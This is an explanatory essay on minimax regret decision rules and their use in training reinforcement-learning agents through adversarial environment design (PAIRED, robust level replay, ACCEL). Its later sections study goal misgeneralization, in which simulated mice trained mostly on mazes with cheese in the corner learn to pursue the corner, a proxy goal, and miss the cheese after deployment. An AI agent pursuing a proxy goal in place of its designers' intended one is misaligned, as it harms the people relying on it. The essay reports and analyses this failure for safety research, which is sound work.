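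### Where the probabilities come from

The main objection to the Bayesian is that one can avoid the problem this way only if one can justify giving state 1 a probability of 1/2. Halpern and Leung describe a robot that falls down a flight of stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. It has broken either one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which the client won't.

| Option | One broken | Ten broken | Largest regret |
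|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check first | 5,001 | −4,999 | **4,999** |

If both cases have a probability of 1/2, checking has the highest expected utility, by a margin of 1. The robot should continue if the probability of one broken cupcake is 0.51, and go back if it is 0.49. As a Bayesian can point out, the three options are almost equally good near 1/2, so a small error in the probability loses little expected utility. But the robot has no evidence that the right probability is near 1/2. Minimax regret picks checking without using a probability, though here too a new option could change the choice.

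According to Binmore, Savage thought it would be "preposterous" to use his theory outside what he called a *small world*. Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with each other, and anyone who meets them acts as if they had probabilities, but those probabilities need not be accurate. A roulette player who feels lucky can bet consistently on the wrong odds. Binmore adds that physicists accept an inconsistency between quantum theory and relativity because each predicts so well in its own domain, which suggests that consistency is not always worth insisting on.

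Savage saw consistency as a way to improve one's judgements. A person can start from snap judgements, work out what they would believe after each possible piece of news, and revise the judgements until everything fits. When Maurice Allais showed that Savage's answers to a set of choices were inconsistent, Savage changed them. But this procedure works only in a small world, where the person can consider in advance all the news that might arrive. In a large world, something will happen that nobody had thought through, and it may then be sensible to rethink one's probabilities from the beginning instead of updating them.

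Another proposal, popular in artificial intelligence, is to give simpler hypotheses a higher probability. Manski objects that "simplicity" is vague and says he knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Binmore does not object to probabilities based on experience, when similar ones have worked well in similar cases, or to Bayesian methods in games, where the rules fix what can happen.

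The large world is also a problem for minimax regret. A chooser has to list the states before computing regret, and leaving a state off the list has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Because one extreme state can decide the choice under minimax regret, omitting it can matter more than it would to the choice of a Bayesian who would have given that state very little weight.

### Rules that use several probability distributions

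Of the two rules already applied to Safe and Risky, one ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a range of probabilities, and the other by their largest expected regret. Neither requires one exact distribution or total ignorance. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, place such rules in a tradition that runs from Wald and Savage to robust control engineering. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, treats full probabilities and no probabilities as the two extremes and puts these rules in between. Both rules amount to Bayesian choice when the set of distributions contains only one, and they become maximin and minimax regret when it contains every distribution.

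These rules face the same tradeoff between row adjunction and independence. Halpern and Leung's comparison of axioms shows that the rule based on expected utility ignores unchosen options but violates independence, while the rule based on expected regret satisfies independence but depends on which options are available.

That dependence shrinks as the set of distributions gets smaller. A and B have the same expected utility if the probability of state 1 is 4/7, or about 0.57. If the chooser is sure that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.5, A's largest expected regret is 1.5 without C and 3.5 with it, while B's is 2.8 and 4, so A ranks higher either way. If the range is 0.3 to 0.6, A's largest expected regret is lower than B's without C (1.8 against 2.8) but higher with it (4.2 against 4). In general, unchosen options can reverse the ranking of two options only if the distributions in the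 set disagree about which is better. If they all favour one, it has the lower expected regret under each of them and so the lower maximum.

A set of distributions either includes a distribution or leaves it out, with no degrees in between, and this causes trouble when evidence arrives. Suppose a passer-by tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This is more likely if only one is broken, but the usual method updates each distribution separately and keeps them all. The robot would still favour neither case, even if the passer-by had said the first 990 were intact.

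Halpern and Leung's remedy is to give each distribution a weight between 0 and 1, and to pick the option that minimises

max over distributions of [weight × expected regret under that distribution]

The rule multiplies each distribution's weight by the probability of the new evidence under that distribution, then rescales the weights so that the highest is 1. The first 100 cupcakes are all intact with a probability of 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. If both weights start at 1 and the robot finds the first 100 intact, the weight for ten broken cupcakes falls to about 0.39. The largest weighted regret is then about 3,900 for continuing and 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues. If it learns that the first 991 are intact, ten cannot be broken, and the rule coincides with Bayesian choice. When a stable process produces the evidence, the weights increasingly favour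 the distributions closest to the truth, and the rule again approaches Bayesian choice.

The weights respond to evidence as probabilities would, but the chooser doesn't average over them, because that would turn the set into a single distribution and bring back expected utility. The weights can also express ignorance over an infinite list of hypotheses, since all of them can start at 1, whereas no probability distribution can give every item on such a list the same positive probability. Epstein and Schneider proposed discarding any distribution under which the evidence was too improbable compared with the others. That method also allows learning, but Halpern and Leung object that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Choices under Halpern and Leung's rule still depend on which options are available until the evidence settles which distribution is correct.

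All these rules assume that each distribution correctly describes how the evidence arises, for instance that the passer-by counts accurately. Adusumilli drops this assumption too. He allows every possible prior and every model within a certain distance of the original one. The best decision is then a minimax decision with an exponentially adjusted loss, which gives large losses more than proportional weight. The chooser no longer has to trust a prior or an exact model, but must decide how far from the truth the model might be.

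## How agents are trained to minimise their maximum regret

Designers who train an agent in simulation often know what situations it could meet but not how likely each one is. For a warehouse robot, they can simulate any arrangement of objects in a bin without knowing which arrangements are typical. They still have to choose which situations, or levels, to train on. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) matches three ways of choosing levels to three of the rules that Milnor compared.

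### Training methods as decision rules

When policies are the options and levels are the states, the option set is the class of policies that training can produce. This class depends on the agent's network, what the agent observes and what actions it can take.

| Training method | Levels the agent trains on | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Random levels, all equally likely | Equal-probability choice |
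| Minimax adversary | Levels where the agent's return is lowest | Maximin |
| Regret-based training | Levels where the agent's regret is highest | Minimax regret |

If the random levels are drawn with unequal probabilities, domain randomisation corresponds to expected utility with those probabilities. Dennis and colleagues prove that, in finite problems, designers can implement almost any ranking of deterministic policies by choosing levels in response to the policy. The ranking only has to meet two conditions. It must tie policies that are certain to give the same fixed result, and it must never place a policy above another whose worst result is better than that policy's best.

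An adversary trained to lower the agent's return tends to build levels that no agent can solve, such as a maze with a walled-off goal. In one experiment, such an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot and, once it could push at full strength, kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training. An adversary trained to raise regret is not rewarded for making a task impossible, because regret is zero where every policy fails.

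Dennis and colleagues also give a condition under which minimax regret yields a policy that succeeds on every solvable level. Every result must count as a success or a failure, the gap in return between successes and failures must be larger than the spread within either group, and some policy must succeed on every solvable level. For example, suppose a steady policy earns 75 on each of five levels, while each of five specialists earns 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four. Whatever the probabilities of the levels, some specialist has an expected return of at least 80, so expected-value training never selects the steady policy. Minimax regret does, because the steady policy's largest regret is 25 and each specialist's is 100.

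This example works only if the agent cannot choose at random. An agent that picks a specialist at random averages 80 on every level, so its expected regret is only 20, even though it fails one time in five. The guarantee therefore holds for deterministic policies, but the networks in these experiments choose actions partly at random during training.

### The game and its equilibrium

*Unsupervised environment design* treats training as a game in which an adversary chooses levels and an agent learns to act on them. In the regret version, the adversary's score is the agent's regret. The game is *zero-sum* because any increase in regret helps the adversary as much as it hurts the agent. The best possible return on a given level doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the agent can lower its regret by raising its return, which ordinary reinforcement learning on the adversary's levels trains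 it to do.

At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither the agent nor the adversary can do better by changing only its own strategy. So no level gives the agent more regret than the average over the adversary's levels, and no other policy has less average regret on those levels. The agent's policy is therefore a minimax regret policy, and the adversary's distribution over levels is the worst-case prior, as in the earlier game between a chooser and an opponent.

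### From a rival agent to edited levels

Dennis and colleagues turned this game into an algorithm called PAIRED. It trains three networks at once: the agent, a rival agent, and an adversary that designs levels. In the maze experiments, the adversary placed the agent, a goal and up to 50 blocks on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. Each round had four steps:

1. The adversary builds a maze.
2. The agent and the rival each attempt it several times.
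3. The program estimates regret as the rival's best return minus the agent's average return.
4. The adversary and the rival learn to raise this estimate, and the agent learns to lower it.

If agents get more reward for solving a maze faster, the adversary scores highest with the easiest maze that the rival solves and the agent does not. As the agent improves, the adversary has to find harder mazes. In a hand-designed labyrinth that the agents had never seen, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a minimax adversary and 0% for agents trained with domain randomisation. In another unfamiliar maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%.

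The equilibrium argument requires the rival and the adversary to find their best joint strategy. If they only reach a point where neither can improve by changing its own strategy alone, the agent is guaranteed just to do at least as well as the rival on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the rival performs poorly. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that, in a car-racing game, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the rival.

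Jiang and colleagues adapted prioritised level replay, an existing method that generates levels at random and keeps the most useful ones in a buffer. Their version, *robust* prioritised level replay, alternates between two kinds of round. In one, the agent plays a new random level without learning from it, and the program estimates the agent's regret and stores the level if the estimate is high enough. In the other, the agent replays a stored level and learns from it, and the program updates the estimate.

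Experience from random levels is discarded because training on it would pull the agent towards good average performance. Jiang and colleagues prove that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and a tenth of the training levels are random, the agent's maximum regret at equilibrium exceeds the smallest achievable by at most 0.2. If half are random, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1 anyway. Without the random levels, an equilibrium policy minimises maximum regret.

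Random search rarely finds a complicated level in a large space. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced ACCEL, which also edits stored levels. After the agent trains on a high-regret maze, the program adds or removes a few blocks or moves the goal, estimates the agent's regret on the new maze, and stores that maze if the estimate is high. This assumes that similar levels usually have similar regret. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built mazes with more blocks and longer solutions than the other methods. Its agents came close to solving every test maze, while agents trained with level replay solved less than 80%.

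### Estimating the best possible return

Designers can measure an agent's return on a level by running it there. To calculate regret, they also need the highest return that any policy could earn on that level, which usually means solving the level first. All these algorithms therefore rely on estimates.

An exact solver avoids the problem where someone can write one. For small mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a graph algorithm to find the best possible return. PAIRED uses the rival's return instead. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a poor approximation and contrasts it with FARR, a 2022 method that trains a policy towards the optimum for each level it evaluates. FARR's approach is more direct but takes a lot of computation.

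Level replay can estimate regret as the best return so far on a level minus either the agent's recent average return or the return its network predicts. Another common score, *positive value loss*, averages the amounts by which the agent does better than its network predicted. It needs no separate benchmark, but Jiang and colleagues describe it as highly biased because it depends on the agent's current and possibly poor policy.

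For example, the mouse that takes 60 steps to reach cheese 20 steps away has a regret of 0.27. If it has never found a shorter route, its current return is also the best so far, so its estimated regret is zero. An adversary using this estimate would not choose the maze.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two of these scores on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation simulator, chosen so that success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. True regret falls as success rises, but the score based on the best return so far rose slightly. Positive value loss varied so much that levels the robot had already mastered could score as high as those it was still learning. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot's network predicts returns badly because the robot sees only a little of its surroundings.

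They also ranked levels by the robot's failure rate, using only levels they knew were solvable. On those levels, the failure rate is close to true regret, and training on the highest-ranked ones worked about as well as the best method they tested. So poor estimates of regret explain much of the disappointing performance of regret-based methods on this task. The same ranking did badly when the pool included unsolvable levels, where the robot always fails but its regret is zero.

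Their own method uses *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. It is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses learnability. But learnability is a different objective from regret. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, a solvable level that the agent always fails has the largest possible regret, 1, but a learnability of 0. Training on learnability can therefore help an agent improve quickly without fixing its worst failures.

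*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate regret from an attempt even if the agent failed it. If the agent's network predicts a return of 0.8 at some point in the attempt, and the agent ends up with 0.3, it has probably missed about 0.5. This estimate improved several training methods, but an overoptimistic network can give unsolvable levels high scores. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, which again excludes solvable levels where the agent's regret may be largest.

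### A benchmark that moves during training

When regret is estimated against the best return so far, a single good run can change which policy looks better. Suppose policy P earns 0.5 on each of two levels, and policy Q earns 0.7 on level 1 and 0.2 on level 2. If the best returns so far are 0.7 and 0.5, the largest estimated regret is 0.2 for P and 0.3 for Q, so P ranks higher. If a later run earns 0.9 on level 1, P's largest estimated regret rises to 0.4 while Q's stays at 0.3, so Q ranks higher.

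The arithmetic is the same as when option C made the chooser switch from A to B, but here the option set has not changed. If a policy that earns 0.9 was available all along, Q's true maximum regret was always smaller than P's, and the program has only corrected an error. Because the program trains on the estimate, however, the correction also changes the agent's training objective. If nobody ever finds the better run, training continues to favour P.

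In a deterministic environment, the best return so far on a level can only rise towards the true maximum. A rival agent's return can also fall, because the rival keeps learning and may get worse at a level it once solved.

Random rewards also cause errors in estimated regret. Suppose a level gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The true expected regret is zero, but once the agent has received a 1, its best return so far exceeds the average by 0.5. More training cannot remove this gap, so the adversary may keep choosing a level from which the agent can learn nothing.

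### When training goes round in circles

Even with exact regrets, the agent and the adversary may never reach an equilibrium. Suppose the earlier options A and B are policies, where A earns 5 on both levels and B earns 8 on level 1 and 1 on level 2. While the agent follows A, the adversary chooses level 1, where A's regret is 3. The agent then learns B, and the adversary moves to level 2, where B's regret is 4. The agent returns to A, and the cycle repeats.

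This circling comes from the way each side reacts to the other's latest move, and a different algorithm can stop it. It is not the cycle of pairwise preferences that makes a money pump possible, because minimax regret ranks A above B throughout. That kind of cycle comes from the rule itself and would remain however accurately someone computed the regrets. If the agent can randomise, it does best by following A with probability 4/7, which gives it an expected regret of about 1.7 on either level.

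One remedy is *fictitious play*, in which each side responds to the average of the other's past moves. In the A and B example, the share of rounds in which the agent follows A approaches 4/7. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that such averages approach the value of any finite zero-sum game. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) uses this result to compute treatment rules, and at every step it bounds how far the current rule's maximum regret is from the smallest achievable. But each step requires a best response to the other side, and finding one could take a whole training run for a neural network.

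The equilibrium argument for PAIRED also assumes that the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, but training adjusts a neural network's weights in small steps. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that neither the minimax theorem nor the usual convergence results apply to a game between two such networks.

The field's first convergence guarantee relies on a simplified adversary, which adjusts the probabilities of a fixed, finite list of levels instead of designing levels with a network. The adversary also receives a bonus for spreading those probabilities out, and it learns much faster than the agent. The bonus changes the objective slightly. With 1,000 levels and a weight of 0.01, it is at most about 0.07.

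Under these conditions, and some technical ones, at least one version of the agent during training is approximately *stationary*, meaning that small changes to its weights would barely improve the objective. This guarantee is weaker than minimax regret, since a very different policy might have a much smaller maximum regret. The final version of the agent also might not be approximately stationary.

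The practical algorithm departs further from the theorem because it replaces low-scoring levels during training and uses a more elaborate learning method. Still, in mazes with an exact solver, the version that used true regret did clearly better than every other method on the agents' worst solvable levels. In XLand-Minigrid, a harder set of tasks without such a solver, the new approach beat earlier methods only when it used learnability.

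### Learned worlds and language models

All these methods need a simulator that can produce many levels. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) replaced the simulator with a *world model*, a network that predicts the next image of a game from recent images and actions. They trained the model on recorded play from seven video games, then trained agents entirely inside it. Each training level consisted of a starting image and a number of steps for the model to generate, and level replay favoured levels where the agent did better than the agent had predicted. The agents handled unseen levels of the real games better than agents trained with earlier methods. However, a world model can wrongly predict a reward, which would also look like an unexpectedly good result.

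The term "minimax regret" can mislead when applied to large language models. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn from several sources of data, such as coding problems and conversations. Its algorithm mostly samples the source on which the model currently has the highest *loss*, a measure of error. The algorithm aims to make the worst source's loss as small as possible, which is maximin. "Regret" here is the gap between the current worst loss and the smallest achievable worst loss, added up over all training steps.

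The difference affects what a model would train on. Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 2.0 on poetry and 0.3 on arithmetic, and the model's current losses are 2.1 and 1.5. Maximin training samples poetry, where the loss is higher but can fall by only 0.1. Training on regret in Savage's sense would sample arithmetic, where the loss can fall by 1.2.

### The rule and the agent it selects

The objections from decision theory are about whoever applies minimax regret. In training, the designers and their program apply it to select a policy. The selected policy turns observations into actions and need not calculate regret.

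Dennis and colleagues tested whether agents should receive regret as their reward. Agents that received the ordinary reward learned to solve longer mazes than those that received regret, probably because regret also depended on the performance of another agent, which the learning agent could neither see nor control. The agents in the labyrinth test received regret as their reward and still did well. In either case, the finished policy acts only on what it observes in the maze.

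At an exact equilibrium, the selected policy is also optimal for a Bayesian with the worst-case prior, and that prior is fixed once training ends. If someone later invents a better policy, the trained agent's behaviour doesn't change. Unselected policies matter again only if the designers retrain with a different set of policies, so only the designers' choice depends on them.

The equilibrium often doesn't fully determine the agent's behaviour. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) note that many policies can share the smallest maximum regret and still perform very differently on common levels. Which of these policies training finds then depends on chance and the network's starting weights, and training may stall before the agent improves on those levels. Their refined objective keeps the smallest maximum regret and then minimises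 regret on the remaining levels in stages. They prove that the resulting policy acts consistently with a Bayesian policy in every situation it can reach, but their algorithm must find an exact equilibrium at each stage.

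## The guarantee against learning the wrong goal, and how it was tested

Researchers developed regret-based training to make agents learn faster and perform well on unfamiliar levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that it also helps stop a capable agent from pursuing the wrong goal. They prove one theorem about expected-value training and another about minimax regret, and compare the two methods on simulated mice.

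### Distinguishing levels

An agent can go through training with a proxy goal if pursuing that goal is rarely a mistake there. The theorems therefore classify levels by what can happen when an agent pursues the proxy goal perfectly:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than a chosen amount, C.

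If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so the maze is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can run to the corner, stay there and earn nothing, so the maze is distinguishing. The exception is a maze with walls all round the cheese, which is non-distinguishing because every policy earns zero. Every level belongs to one class or the other when C is zero, but when C is larger, some belong to neither, because pursuing the proxy goal there loses some reward but never more than C.

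Because the definition uses the word "some", a maze can count as distinguishing even if a mouse with the proxy goal might happen to find the cheese. For example, if walls cut off the corner but not the cheese, no policy can reach the corner, so all policies are equally good under the proxy goal, including one that never goes near the cheese.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study cases where β is larger than α. The danger is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, for example if the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes but could be anywhere after deployment. The designers must be able to train on distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, with a reward that is correct on those levels, but they don't need to know the proxy goal or which levels are distinguishing.

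### What each objective permits

Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so both theorems allow a tolerance, ε. In the first, returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is at most ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly on every level. After deployment, its average true return is more than β × C below the best possible.

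The proof constructs a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal on every level. On each distinguishing level, this policy loses more than C of the true return. On every other level, it is also optimal for the true goal. In training, it loses at most 1 on a share α of the levels, so its average loss is at most α, which is at most ε. After deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

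If 1% of training mazes are distinguishing and a mouse that runs to the corner loses 0.8 on each, its average loss in training is 0.008. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may therefore produce this mouse. If every maze after deployment is distinguishing, its average loss is 0.8.

The second theorem says that if a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best possible on *any* distribution of levels. The proof takes three steps:

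1. The policy can see which level it is on, so some policy acts optimally on every level. The smallest achievable maximum regret is therefore zero.
2. The trained policy's regret is then at most ε on every level.
3. On any distribution of levels, its average regret is also at most ε. Because one policy is best on every level, this average regret equals the shortfall from the best possible average return.

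The mouse that runs to the corner has a maximum regret of 0.8, so a tolerance of 0.01 rules it out no matter how rare distinguishing mazes are. The proof uses neither α nor the proxy goal, so it covers every cause of a large loss, including bumping into walls.

The guarantee is about returns, so it doesn't show that the agent has exactly the intended goal. With a discount of 0.999 per step, a mouse could take a detour of about 100 steps to visit the corner before eating the cheese and still have a regret below 0.1, which a tolerance of 0.1 would permit. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires a low true reward, so this behaviour would not count.

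An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee. If the adversary's levels give the agent an average regret within δ of the true maximum, the agent's shortfall is at most ε + δ. A δ of 0.05 would weaken it only slightly, but an adversary that fails to produce the mazes where the mouse loses 0.8 could have a δ of nearly 0.8, which would make the guarantee almost useless.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse: a policy that is within ε of the best on every possible distribution must have a maximum regret of at most ε, because a distribution can put all its weight on the level where the policy's regret is highest. Designers who want protection against every possible shift therefore need an approximate minimax regret policy, though methods other than regret-based training might also find one. If they know what levels the agent will meet after deployment, they can train for the highest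 average performance on those.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that how close an agent comes to the best possible return does not show whether it caused a catastrophe or only missed a gain. They propose measuring an agent against the *baseline value*, the result if nobody deploys it. To judge how bad a harmful result is, they also use the *orthogonal value*, the result of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, that could mean replacing a city that players have built with a random arrangement of blocks.

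Suppose the best possible result is 1, the baseline is 0.9 and the orthogonal value is 0. Compared with having no agent, an agent with a regret of 0.05 leaves people better off, while one with a regret of 0.2 leaves them with a ninth less. The second theorem therefore rules out harm on average only if ε is smaller than the gap between the best result and the baseline. In the cheese mazes, a mouse that misses the cheese earns zero, the same result as having no mouse, so experiments there can show a lost benefit but not a catastrophe.

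### When one policy is best on every level

The theorem's guarantee depends on the first step of its proof, and most of the earlier examples have no equivalent step. Option A gave 5 in both states, and B gave 8 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, so the chooser had to accept some regret. If the chooser could see the state first, the best plan would be to take B in state 1 and A in state 2, which gives 8 and 5 with no regret in either state. A policy that observes the whole maze is this kind of plan.

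The classical objections to minimax regret then have nothing to act on:

- **Unchosen options.** If C becomes available, with 12 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, the chooser takes it in state 1 and still takes A in state 2. C changes the plan only because the chooser uses it.
- **Cycles.** The best plan has no regret in a comparison with any other plan, so the chooser would never pay to exchange it. A money pump cannot start from there.
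- **Excessive caution.** A chooser who sees the state takes Bold when Bold is better and Careful when Careful is better, and gives up nothing in a common state to guard against a rare one.
- **Recklessness.** The chooser takes Risky only in the good state.

The smallest achievable expected regret is zero under every prior, so every prior is a worst-case prior, and a new option can no longer seem to change the chooser's beliefs. All minimax regret policies earn the best possible return on every level, so they can no longer perform differently on common levels.

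But maximizing expected utility selects the same policies if every level has some weight, because a policy that falls short on any level then has a lower average than one that is best on every level. At the exact optimum, minimax regret is coherent but has no advantage over an average that covers every level. If the levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one have no weight, the two objectives differ even at the optimum, because a mouse that always runs to the corner then also has the highest possible average.

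### Where each objective allows errors

For imperfect policies, the two objectives can rank the same agents in opposite orders. In this example, 1% of training mazes are distinguishing.

| Mouse | Loss on non-distinguishing mazes | Loss on distinguishing mazes | Average loss in training | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to the corner | 0 | 0.8 | **0.008** | 0.8 |
| Finds the cheese slowly | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.05** |

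Expected-value training favours the mouse that runs to the corner, and minimax regret favours the slow one. The slow mouse does better by 0.75 per maze if all mazes after deployment are distinguishing, but worse by 0.042 per maze if they are like the training mazes, where its protection is rarely needed. The objection about rare states therefore applies again when no perfect policy is attainable.

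The complaint about unchosen options doesn't apply if designers measure regret against the true best return on each level. That return doesn't depend on which imperfect policies the network could learn, so adding another one can't change how the rest are ranked. It can change the ranking if designers only estimate the best return from what their agents have achieved.

Both theorems write their tolerance as ε, but limiting maximum regret to ε is a stricter requirement than limiting average loss to ε. Every policy that meets the first requirement also meets the second, while the reverse is often false. The second theorem therefore reaches a stronger conclusion partly because it starts from a stronger assumption.

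Expected-value training would give similar protection if it came close enough to the optimum. If distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels, an average loss of at most ε in training means an average loss of at most ε/α on the distinguishing levels. Keeping that loss to 0.01 requires a training average within 0.0001 of the best when the share is 1%, and within 0.0000001 when it is one in 100,000.

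Equal tolerances therefore don't mean equal training effort. A mouse can get its average loss down to 0.008 without learning that the cheese matters, but to get its maximum regret that low it has to do well in every maze. The adversary's search for the worst levels also takes further computation. The theorems don't cover how much training either objective needs, so the case for regret-based training depends on what it achieves with a limited amount of training.

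### Three worlds for a mouse

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three worlds, each a 13-by-13 grid with walls placed at random on about a quarter of the squares. The mouse moves one square at a time and sees the whole grid, as the second theorem requires. Each attempt lasts at most 128 steps.

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
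| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese usually elsewhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish usually apart |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Cheese on a Dish, reaching either object ends the attempt, so a mouse that goes to the dish first loses the cheese. In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up a key. Collecting every key makes sense when keys are scarce but wastes time when there are ten keys and only three chests. The classification is only approximate in this world, because the best route depends on where everything is.

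The share of distinguishing levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. For comparison, some agents trained on no distinguishing levels, and others trained only on distinguishing levels. The expected-value method was domain randomisation. The regret-based methods were robust level replay and ACCEL, which edits the levels it stores.

Each regret-based method was tested with two measures of regret, one based on the highest return achieved so far on a level and the other on the best possible return, computed exactly. In the cheese worlds, the exact calculation needed only the shortest path, but in Keys and Chests it compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

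Agents trained for 200 million steps in the cheese worlds and 400 million in Keys and Chests. The researchers repeated each run with eight random seeds in Cheese in the Corner, three in Cheese on a Dish and five in Keys and Chests, then measured the average return on 256 distinguishing levels. They discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a mouse that reaches the cheese within the time limit earns at least 0.88, and one that misses it earns nothing. A low average in the cheese worlds therefore means that the mouse often missed the cheese or couldn't reach it, not that it reached the cheese slowly.

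The mice with low returns on distinguishing levels were pursuing the wrong goal, rather than failing to find their way around. They still reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. The mice also did well on non-distinguishing levels, except in Keys and Chests when their training had included no such levels.

### When domain randomisation fails

In both Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, domain randomisation produced mice with the wrong goal unless about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in a game where the agent collects a coin, though they didn't try smaller percentages.

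The first theorem shows only that expected-value training can end with the wrong goal. Which goal an agent learns depends partly on how the goals appear to it. The main experiments in Cheese on a Dish gave the network six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to bias it towards the dish. With one copy of each, domain randomisation was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Extra copies of the dish's position made domain randomisation much more likely to fail, but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

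Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this dependence more widely. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in small mazes, then tested them in mazes with two objects. The agents tended to pursue objects with the same shape as their training goal more than objects with the same colour. When agents were trained on one goal and then another, features of the first goal still attracted them.

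The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on an agent's choices in some pairs, and the scores predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the other pairs. They didn't test regret-based training. An adversary that measures regret doesn't need to predict which feature will attract the agent, because it selects levels by how badly the agent does. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained each agent on a single task, so their results don't show how well regret-based training removes a goal left over from an earlier task.

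### How far regret-based training helped

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods avoided the wrong goal when 1% of training mazes were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regrets was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, including one in 100,000.

At that share, a run of 200 million steps with domain randomisation includes about 1.6 million mazes, of which only about 16 are distinguishing. ACCEL draws about as many random mazes, but once it has found a distinguishing one with high regret, it can make many variants by changing the walls or the mouse's starting square. Level replay can only repeat the mazes it has drawn, and it was the least robust of the regret-based methods when it also had to estimate regret.

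According to the second theorem, an approximate minimax regret policy is robust regardless of the share of distinguishing levels in training. In the tests, however, the methods became less robust as that share fell, because their adversaries found fewer of those levels. The theorem assumes that the adversary finds the highest regret or comes close to it, so these failures don't contradict it.

Some weaknesses remained even where the average return was good. The researchers took one maze and moved the cheese to 122 squares. Agents trained with stronger methods, or with more distinguishing levels, found the cheese in more of these squares. Some still failed to find it in certain squares, so they were not perfect minimax regret policies.

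In another test, the distinguishing mazes in training had cheese only within a small region around the corner, but the test mazes could have it anywhere. Regret-based training sometimes helped the mouse find cheese outside the region, while domain randomisation did poorly for every size of region. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only levels the adversary can choose.

### The failure in Keys and Chests

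ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests when it had to estimate regret. With three chests in the maze instead of ten, a mouse is less likely to open several by chance, so the highest return seen so far may be well below the maximum possible.

For example, suppose a mouse earns 1.0 on a level with many keys, where its best return so far is 1.2 and the maximum possible is 2.8. Its estimated regret is 0.2, but its true regret is 1.8. On a level with many chests, suppose it earns 2.0, where its best return so far is 2.5 and the maximum is again 2.8. Its estimated regret is 0.5 and its true regret is 0.8. An adversary that relies on the estimates selects the level with many chests, although true regret is more than twice as high on the level with many keys.

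Abdel Sadek and colleagues think that ACCEL's level editing became a disadvantage here because the biased regret estimates misdirected the adversary. ACCEL succeeded when it used exact regrets. Mead and colleagues report that common regret estimates fail to identify difficult levels and that the problem worsens in larger environments, so ACCEL's failure may be more typical of realistic tasks than the successes in the cheese worlds.

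The best results therefore came from a method that few designers could use. Someone who can compute the shortest path to the cheese could program the mouse to follow it instead of training it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues include the exact solver to simulate a better estimator than those now available. Their results show that regret-based training can work if the estimates are good, but they don't show how to get good estimates for tasks that nobody can solve.

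### Whether more ordinary training would have been enough

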